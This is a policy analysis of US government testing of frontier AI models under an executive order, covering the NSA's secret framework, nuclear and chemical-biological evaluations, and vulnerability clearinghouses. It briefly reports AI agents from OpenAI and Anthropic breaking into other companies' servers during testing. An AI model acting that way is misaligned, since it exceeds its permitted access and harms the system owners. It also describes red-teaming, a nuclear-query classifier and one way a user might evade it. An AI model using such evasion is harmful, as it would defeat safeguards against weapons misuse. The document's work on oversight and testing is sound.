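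"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could offer one week and still comply with the order. The period depends on the developer's plans, and section 3 doesn't require the developer to wait if the testers are still working when the planned date arrives. The word "other" suggests that the drafters considered the government itself a trusted partner. If a developer plans a public launch without first giving partners access, the order gives no date to count back from. The natural solution would be to use the public launch date, but that is a guess about what the framework does.

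### What the NSA's director determines

Under Section 3(a), the three departments must "determine the threshold" for a covered frontier model. The next sentence begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". It isn't clear whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models are above it, or does both.

Grammatically, "such a determination" should refer to the threshold, because the previous sentence is about determining the threshold. On that reading, the director would set the threshold after consulting the listed officials, and the order would name nobody to decide whether a particular model meets it. Section 3(b)(i) has developers take that question to "the Federal Government" in general.

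Most commentators, including Defense One and Koopman, think the director decides on each model. This makes practical sense, since somebody has to look at the classified results and give the developer an answer. On this reading, the three departments would set the standard together and the NSA would apply it. The Federation of American Scientists believes the director both sets the standard and applies it.

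In a letter to the White House, Senator Budd interprets the order as also letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers. The order says only that the departments should share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate". If Budd is right, the director could label a model and also withhold the results that led to the label.

The framework may have cleared this up. Unnamed sources told Axios that various administration officials, rather than a single office, would take part in reviews. That does not settle who decides when those officials disagree.

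### A framework for invited companies

On August 3, a White House official said the administration had finished the framework on time. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems during testing (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and the company's coming models.

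The government presented the framework to companies the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those at the meeting, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not seen the details of the final version beforehand.

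Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who spoke to Axios about the meetings. They said that only a limited number of government employees would have access to a model during the 30 days, and that the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. This suggests that agencies would hold their own copies, which would let them test a model without the developer watching but would also make a theft more damaging.

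According to the same sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed (not open-weight) model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". The order's definition, by contrast, depends on hacking ability alone. If the reports are accurate, officials might be able to cover a model under the framework because of some other danger.

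Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Results from an early version can be misleading because further training may make the model much more capable. But a developer that submits a nearly finished model has little time to fix what the testers find. The advice therefore makes more sense if the government mainly wants to warn defenders about what is coming than if it hopes to change the model.

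Many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would get the details. Semafor noted that this makes it hard for companies that missed the briefing to decide whether to join. This is odd for a voluntary program, since a small developer must decide without knowing the terms.

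It is unclear how much the government has used the scheme. In late August, Kosiba would not say which companies were talking to the NSA or whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One concluded that these remarks did not show that the program was fully operating. Semafor had expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, so some developers may simply have continued tests they had agreed to before.

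The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is the June export controls on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's decision that month to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both happened before the framework existed, so although they help explain why a company might be afraid to refuse, they don't show how the NSA's scheme works.

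### The lawsuit over the text

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. On August 3, the White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." Four days later, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act.

The agencies produced nothing, and Protect Democracy sued on September 1. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, but not the NSA or CISA. The group said it wanted only the framework's text, the terms and names of the participants, and the rules for granting access, not the classified benchmark or threshold.

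Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also asks the court to speed up the process. It argues that developers release new models every few weeks or months and the government may apply the framework to each one, so information that arrived at the end of an ordinary lawsuit could be out of date. The complaint also contrasts the government's secrecy with the disclosures that followed OpenAI's July incident, in which AI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and outside researchers had published an analysis based on roughly 1,300 agent transcripts.

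The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI was explaining a past event, while the government is protecting a test it wants to use again. But it shows that people can publish a lot about dangerous AI behavior without telling readers how to reproduce it.

On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four groups of records, including the framework itself and documents on its legal authority. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement that month. But on October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. One was a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

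The government withheld this document under three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 privileged communications such as internal deliberations and legal advice. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Part of the document may be classified, for instance if it reveals something about the threshold, but the government said it couldn't separate out any part for release. Exemption 5 seems to fit the May draft of the order better than a finished framework whose contents officials had already discussed with companies. A judge could still decide that the exemptions don't apply.

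### How much secrecy the tests need

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed hacking tests could help attackers. The NSA also has a reason to keep its benchmark classified that CAISI mostly lacks. If the benchmark's tasks draw on flaws the NSA has found in foreign networks, publishing the tasks would show the owners of those networks what to repair.

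This argument doesn't apply to the whole framework. A foreign spy would learn little from the wording of a confidentiality clause or the name of the office that receives requests. Where the government stores models is more sensitive, but it could leave that out. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* describes the White House's defense as a claim that parts of the evaluation need to remain secret, and withholding parts is easier to justify than withholding everything.

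Secrecy mainly disadvantages people outside the scheme. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told The Morning Dispatch (*The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*) that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. Campus Technology adds that customers, small developers and policymakers can't tell whether officials apply the rules consistently. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI, which tests American models before release.

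### Setting a standard and applying it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. This objection is weaker if the director decides only on individual models, because the Treasury and CISA would then share responsibility for the standard. But they may defer to the NSA, which knows far more about attacking networks than the Treasury does.

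Many regulators both write and apply rules, but they usually publish those rules, and a company can challenge a decision it disagrees with. Under EO 14409, the standard is secret, the developer may not see its results, and section 5 creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Combining the two roles is therefore more worrying here than at an ordinary regulator.

If the NSA labeled a harmless model as dangerous, the developer would probably complain, and other officials might review the case. But the developer would have no reason to object if the NSA missed a dangerous model, and nobody outside government would know that the test had failed until someone used the model in an attack. Outside checks are therefore most valuable for models that the NSA has cleared.

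The agency also has an interest in a low threshold, which would give it early access to more models, as Kosiba says it wants. The White House wants quick releases, which favors a higher threshold. There is no public evidence that either interest has influenced the threshold, but an outside reviewer would be better placed to notice if one had.

### Assessors from federal research centers

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers. These research institutions depend on federal money, but contractors run them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for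 Defense Analyses.

They already have experience with AI and cybersecurity, along with secure facilities and staff who could work with classified tests. They also don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal borrows this arrangement from FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use.

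The centers would be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA. Each has a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors it, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the candidates already work with the agencies behind the benchmark. A center that depends on Defense Department funding may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its test is flawed. Having the assessors also report to someone outside the department, such as the congressional intelligence committees, would reduce this problem.

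The Federation of American Scientists admits that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. Time could be a bigger difficulty than money, because an assessor that had to review every model would use up part of a period that lasts 30 days at most. An extra assessor would also give more people access to an unreleased model, and possibly create more copies to protect.

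A less demanding version would have the centers check the benchmark itself, perhaps twice a year, and retest a sample of models after release. Neither step would delay a launch. The centers could look for tasks that a model might solve by finding the answers online, as CAISI did with Cybench, and check whether the threshold misses models that succeed at realistic attacks. The assessors could then publish a short statement on whether the test was sound, without revealing the questions.

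## The Energy Department and testing for nuclear, chemical and biological risk

The benchmark under EO 14409 measures only hacking ability. The Energy Department and its nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, are responsible for testing models for nuclear danger. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page on its national security work, states that the department leads nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models "on behalf of the U.S. government". The department also coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats. Other agencies could take over parts of the chemical and biological work, but the law restricts most of the knowledge needed to test models for nuclear danger to the weapons program.

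### Secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines its own category of secrets, called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes information that officials have declassified or removed from the category.

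Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later the Energy Department sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together, and a judge temporarily blocked its publication. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

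This makes it hard for outsiders to test models for nuclear risk. If a model describes part of a weapon, a tester without a clearance can't tell whether the description is correct, and a weapons designer who confirmed it would reveal a secret. The people who can check such answers work mostly for the Energy Department, its laboratories and the Defense Department. They can't simply give developers the correct answers. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, officials may declassify Restricted Data only if publishing it poses no "undue risk". If the data mainly concerns military use of atomic weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president settles any dispute.

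The law might discourage developers from testing on their own. It punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson argue that a developer who has publicly warned of nuclear risks would find it harder to deny having had reason to believe this. By the same logic, a company's own worrying test results could become evidence against it. This use of the Act is speculative because it relies heavily on one preliminary ruling about a magazine article, but it gives a cautious company a reason to work with NNSA.

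Researchers outside government have mostly worked around the problem. VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from a disarmament research center in Vienna, notes that AI researchers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones, perhaps because progress seems to require classified access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) instead covers the security of nuclear facilities and materials. The forum, an industry body, had consulted nuclear experts, who counted the theft of material for a bomb among the worst outcomes.

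The Frontier Model Forum also argues that physical barriers make the nuclear risk from AI smaller than the biological or cyber risk. Someone with a perfect weapon design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make and closely guarded. A model's design advice would therefore help a government or a well-funded group much more than it would help an amateur.

### Weapons designers and classified computers

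Three of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, specialize in nuclear weapons. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) relies on computer simulation to keep the weapons safe and reliable, and uses AI to speed up the simulations and predict how the weapons will age. People who do this work can recognize a viable weapon design. NNSA also looks for secret nuclear programs abroad, so its staff know what someone trying to build a weapon is likely to need and ask about.

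A test that uses Restricted Data has to run on classified computers, and the developer has to let the government put its model on them. In his October 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, President Biden directed NNSA to build a system for such tests. In December 2025, NNSA asked companies and universities for ideas about AI, including ideas for classified environments to develop and run it in, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

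NNSA's request was part of the administration's push to use AI in science. The main program, the Genesis Mission, combines the department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among 24 companies that signed memoranda to support it, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025). The mission is meant for research rather than safety testing, but it could still make testing easier, because NNSA would have less to arrange if a developer's models were already running on the laboratories' secure computers.

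### How NNSA tested Claude

The best-documented nuclear testing is NNSA's work with Anthropic. In April 2024, NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, with experts trying to get dangerous information out of the model. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

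After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the steps:

1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.
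2. Anthropic built the classifier from the list.
3. Using example prompts from NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked the results, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

With the list, NNSA could tell Anthropic what to look for without explaining the physics that makes each sign suspicious. Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA didn't need to see conversations from Anthropic's customers. But Anthropic has to trust the list, because it would have no way of noticing if NNSA left out a sign that was too secret to share.

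The classifier detects what users are trying to learn, while the red-teaming examined what Claude could tell them. Anthropic published figures for the classifier but no results from the red-teaming, so the public can't tell whether NNSA ever got anything dangerous out of the model.

### What 96 percent accuracy means

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures make it possible to work out the make-up of the test. If *h* is the share of harmful prompts, then

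0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

and *h* is about 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so a program that labeled everything harmful would have been 73 percent accurate. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more useful than the headline figure.

Anthropic used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the published figures come from about 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of some 220 harmful ones and made no mistakes on about 80 harmless ones. The perfect score on harmless prompts is encouraging, but with so few prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent.

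Even a low rate of false alarms matters because real attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon are rare. Suppose users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 of them are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of these. If it also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless conversations, that would add about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

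The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude's traffic, flagging conversations about events in the Middle East that had nothing to do with building weapons. A second system that summarizes groups of flagged conversations identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is better evidence that the classifier works than the artificial test, but the red team used deliberately alarming prompts. A careful user might spread the work over many innocent-looking questions, and Anthropic can't easily count the dangerous conversations that the classifier misses.

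### Whether there is anything to guard

In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

Phillips and Morland weaken this argument, because neither had access to classified documents and both produced work that the government treated as secret. A model trained on much of the public literature might do the same. Khlaaf could still be right that Claude lacks any knowledge that matters. NNSA is best placed to settle this, but publishing an informative answer could reveal which facts are sensitive.

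The arrangement also depends on politics. In early 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop working with Anthropic because of its dispute with the Defense Department over military use, and gave them six months to phase out its products. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. It is unclear whether NNSA's tests continued. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would need the agency's help to update the list of signs or to test a new model against classified knowledge. The models named in public accounts of the testing date from 2024 and are much weaker than Mythos.

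Other companies may find it hard to copy the arrangement. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, but Zhang and Henderson point out that informal talks with the government suit a handful of large developers. They want a clear process that smaller developers can use and published guidance on when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions.

### Chemical and biological weapons

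The born-secret rule for nuclear weapons information has no chemical or biological equivalent. Officials can classify particular findings, but much of the relevant science is in journals and textbooks, and many of the experts work at universities and companies. Several departments have some of the expertise needed to judge a model's answers.

| Department | Relevant knowledge | Known part in testing models |
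|---|---|---|
| Energy | Laboratories that study chemical and biological threats | Coordinates assessments across the government |
| Commerce (CAISI) | Testing methods; borrows specialists from other agencies | Tests for biological and chemical risks |
| Homeland Security | Biological and chemical threats to the public | Works with CAISI on test methods |
| Health and Human Services | Diseases, vaccines and laboratory safety | Unclear |
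| Defense | Protection of troops against chemical and biological agents | Works with CAISI on test methods |

The Energy Department and CAISI could each claim a central role in testing for these risks, and it is unclear how they divide the work. CAISI has published little about what the specialists in its TRAINS taskforce have found.

CAISI and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that is the clearest recent example of government work in this area. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. Unlike earlier tests, which used openly harmful requests, DualChem asks realistic questions, such as how to carry out a chemical synthesis, whose answers could serve good or bad ends.

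Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 percent right. Models often answered even when they recognized that a question could have harmful uses. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This finding is useful for judging safeguards, but less useful for judging how much the models would help a would-be poisoner, because a lack of correct written answers may not be what holds an amateur back.

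Scale kept the questions private. The company offers to build similar tests in other fields and would leave policy decisions to the government. Accepting the offer could save CAISI money, but Scale also builds testing tools for private companies, so CAISI would need to check for conflicts of interest.

Most of the published evidence on biological risk comes from the developers. In its May 2025 system card, a safety document released with a new model, Anthropic described a test from the nonprofit SecureBio. Models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every model managed one or the other, but none managed both in the same design. Anthropic also used SecureBio's questions on unusual biology, although it was unclear what score would indicate real danger.

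Anthropic's tests have since become more demanding. For Mythos 5.1, released later in 2026, the company set two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would need to make a new weapon. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed the lower threshold, but it concluded that the model had not reached the higher one.

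Part of the evidence came from experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third called it a very weak assistant and gave it a score of zero. Because there were so few graders and they disagreed so much, a panel of government chemists who know how real weapons programs succeed or fail would be valuable.

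One advantage of company tests over NNSA's is that outsiders can examine what the company publishes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, for example, noted that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May 2026. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided whether its own model had passed. Its safeguards have also failed, and in August 2026 it disclosed that contractors' conversations had gone without its biological-weapons filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A government test of the model alone would not have caught this, because the fault lay in how the company ran its service.

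Anthropic reported in September that unnamed users had tried to get Claude's help with research that could have led to biological weapons, including a request about making a virus more harmful, according to WDBO. Several developers have added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

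### "Other agencies, as appropriate"

EO 14409 doesn't name the Energy Department, but it directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to work "in coordination with other agencies, as appropriate" when they design the benchmark and the framework for sharing models. Under this wording, they could involve NNSA, whose laboratories have extensive expertise in computing and the security of energy systems.

But the phrase does little for nuclear, chemical or biological testing. The three departments decide when coordination is appropriate, and the benchmark still covers only hacking. The phrase also doesn't apply to the NSA director's determination, which has its own list of people to consult, and the Energy Department isn't on it.

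The gap may be smaller in practice. The strongest general-purpose models are often good at both hacking and science, so the cyber threshold would probably cover many of the models that worry biologists. Developers then give access to "the Federal Government", not only to the NSA, so NNSA and other specialists could use the same 30 days if the framework's rules allow it. If press accounts are accurate, the unpublished framework may also cover dangers other than hacking.

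The scheme is most likely to miss specialized models, such as those trained to design proteins or predict how viruses behave. It also doesn't cover open-weight models. This is a particular problem for nuclear risk because, Zhang and Henderson argue, weights containing retrievable nuclear secrets might themselves be Restricted Data.

The order does not change the Energy Department's existing legal powers. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Atomic Energy Act lets the Energy Secretary subpoena a developer whose model seems to be disclosing nuclear secrets. The Act gives the department no similar power over a model that helps someone make a virus or a nerve agent. For those risks, federal testers depend on CAISI's voluntary agreements. A Senate bill would make evaluation mandatory and put the Energy Department in charge of it.

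## CISA, the Treasury and the defenders who get early access

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An attacker with a similar model could presumably find many of the same flaws. Defenders who get the model first can report the flaws to the software's makers, who then have time to fix them before criminals and foreign spies get a similar model. EO 14409 gives much of this work to the Treasury and to CISA, which protects civilian government networks and helps private companies defend theirs.

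Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that hackers can use AI to write an attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes. In March, the security company Mandiant said that patches came an average of seven days after working attacks. A few weeks of early access could more than make up for that delay, but only if software makers write their patches quickly and users install them. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before it was published.

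### What CISA can do

CISA's main legal power is the binding operational directive, which binds civilian federal agencies but not private companies or the military. A directive can, for example, set a deadline for fixing a dangerous flaw. The White House's order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that would speed up the defense of civilian government systems. Nextgov/FCW's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* reports that CISA released one the following week.

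CISA also has ties with the companies and local bodies that run power, water and hospitals. It sends them advisers, and its staff break into operators' networks, with permission, to show them the weaknesses. The order tells CISA to help operators get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, few of which can afford their own staff to look for security flaws. But CISA can't make a developer supply a model, so it would have to buy access or persuade the developer to provide it.

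CISA helps these operators decide what to repair first by keeping a public catalog of flaws that attackers have already used. In May, CISA (2026) introduced a web form for nominating new ones. As AI finds thousands of flaws, a short list of those that attackers are using becomes more valuable.

### A third of the staff gone

CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). It had 2,389 employees in January 2026, and MeriTalk reported that the number fell further during a shutdown of its parent department.

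The administration's 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 of CISA's 3,732 positions, leaving 2,865. CISA had fewer employees than that in January, which helps explain how its acting director, Nick Andersen, could plan to hire more than 300 people while the White House was asking for cuts. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the request could require 900 layoffs, but the actual number might be lower because so many positions are already empty.

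Cybersecurity Dive puts the administration's proposed cut to CISA's budget at $386 million, MeriTalk at $360 million and Axios at up to $707 million. The outlets may be measuring from different starting points, since CISA was running on temporary funding when the administration made its request.

Under the request, CISA would carry out about 240 fewer test break-ins, a cut of roughly 60 percent, which implies a drop from about 400 to 160. It would also lose 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities. It would gain 50 junior coordinators to work with the states and $66 million for purchases in a program that protects federal networks. On balance, CISA would do more for federal agencies and less for the small operators that it is supposed to help under the order.

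CISA has also had no confirmed director since the end of the Biden administration, and by May it had not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025. One industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom to contact at CISA with information about threats. Some experts doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, in August to examine the damage from the cuts. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin has said the department plans to rebuild CISA over the next year.

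CISA still did not have Anthropic's frontier model Mythos Preview in April. It got full access only in June, without clear instructions from the White House on how to use the model, according to Defense One (2026). By then Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) reported in early July that CISA was using Mythos to search government software for flaws. Because of the delay of about two months, CISA lost a good part of the head start that restricted access is supposed to give defenders.

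### Why the Treasury is in charge

Section 2(d) of EO 14409 requires the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a central office that collects reports of software flaws and gets the flaws fixed. The secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Before the order, CISA had the central role in finding and warning about dangerous flaws, so the order moved part of CISA's job to the Treasury.

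Choosing the Treasury has some logic, since it already works with banks on cybersecurity and large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Politics may also have played a part. A source familiar with President Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. This is one unnamed person's account, and it explains the cuts to CISA better than it explains the choice of the Treasury.

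Security experts mostly disliked the arrangement. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, and wanted the government to restaff CISA instead. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury lacked both the mission and the relationships. Programmers have to trust an office before they tell it about a flaw they haven't fixed, and many of those who maintain widely used software are volunteers with no connection to banking. But the Treasury doesn't do most of the technical work, so its inexperience will matter most when it decides which industries to help first and how much to spend.

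### How the clearinghouse works

On July 14, 12 days after the deadline in the order, the administration launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. Part of its job is to coordinate the search for flaws. If ten companies all point their models at the same program, its maintainers may receive ten reports of one flaw while nobody examines the program next to it. Once someone finds a flaw, Gold Eagle is supposed to handle it roughly as follows:

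1. Anyone can report the flaw through VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs with the government.
2. Software removes duplicate reports and helps check that the flaw is real.
3. Automated tools and analysts rank the flaw by how much harm it could do.
4. The institute's CERT Coordination Center can tell the software's maker privately, so that the maker can prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public.
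5. The clearinghouse alerts the organizations that use the software and helps distribute the patch.

The government can contribute most by ranking flaws and issuing alerts. It knows more than most companies about which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and can tell a water utility to repair one flaw today and leave another until next month. Some industrial equipment can't be patched, so its operators need advice on other ways to protect it. Checking reports of flaws may be less useful than it was, because companies have become much better at telling real flaws from AI-generated mistakes.

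The White House (2026) announced at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws. A month later, CISA described a software tool that can process reports and remove duplicates. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) presents the tool as a joint product with the Treasury. The early steps seem to exist, but there are no public figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how many repairs resulted. The administration also has not named the companies taking part. Anthropic has said it would join. WaterISAC, through which water utilities share security information, confirms in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it is involved and that its members can apply.

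Gold Eagle runs on the government's existing resources. Moussouris warns that the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have the money for enough analysts, and that reports could wait weeks or months. That wait would use up most of the time that early access to a model gives defenders. Participation is also voluntary, and Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that companies sharing information about flaws rely on a law that protects them from lawsuits, and that Congress had extended it only to the end of September. The administration wanted ten more years.

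A central record of unfixed software flaws would also be a valuable target for hackers. Someone who broke into VINCE could learn about weaknesses in many companies' software without attacking each company separately.

Some critics would leave the work to industry. The Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard already run programs, Akrites and Athena, that coordinate repairs to open-source software. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues for decentralized disclosure under common norms, and cites Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos. Industry can probably do much of the work of finding and fixing flaws, but it has less reason to protect a small-town water utility that isn't a customer, and it lacks access to classified intelligence about likely attackers. Gold Eagle would be most useful if it concentrated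 on those gaps.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

Trusted partners get to use a model before its general release, rather than only receiving its findings through a clearinghouse. Section 3(b)(iii) of EO 14409 calls for a framework through which developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select these partners.

The order doesn't say who proposes a partner or who has to agree. In the simplest arrangement, a developer would bring a list of customers, and officials would suggest additions or raise objections. CISA could help because it knows which power companies and hospitals others depend on. Under the order, officials have no stated veto, and the developer can decline to serve a partner they propose. But a developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government may defer to them. The unpublished framework might include a procedure for settling disagreements.

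There are no public criteria for choosing partners. The order gives only two purposes, "secure innovation" and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The first is so broad that it could justify giving a model to almost any well-protected technology company. The second suggests power companies, hospitals and the makers of the software they use. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises would-be partners to engage carefully with the government.

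Early access is also commercially valuable. A software company can use a two-month head start on its rivals to improve its products and win their customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, who warns that without published rules the government would be picking winners. Companies with friends in government or at the developer could get access before smaller ones with a greater need. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, makes the broader criticism that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics.

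Liu's main precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 to plan cyber defense with industry. CISA never published clear membership criteria, and the first members were mostly large companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. CISA's advisory committee later urged it to explain how to join. The case shows that smaller organizations can be left unsure whether they qualify, but it doesn't prove favoritism, since large cloud companies protect many customers and were sensible early choices.

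### Criteria that NIST could publish

Liu wants NIST to write the criteria after public comment and in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Selection would depend on what an organization does and how well it protects the model. A business relationship with the developer wouldn't disqualify an applicant, but it couldn't be the reason for choosing one. The government would also periodically review its partners.

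| Proposed criterion | What an applicant would have to show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | A record of helping a critical sector, and a specific use for the model | New companies have short records |
| Security | The ability to protect access to the model | Small hospitals and utilities may fail |
| Public benefit | A gain in security that matches its commercial advantage | Both are hard to estimate in advance |
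| Accountability | Logs and oversight of how its staff use the model | Needs staff that small operators may lack |

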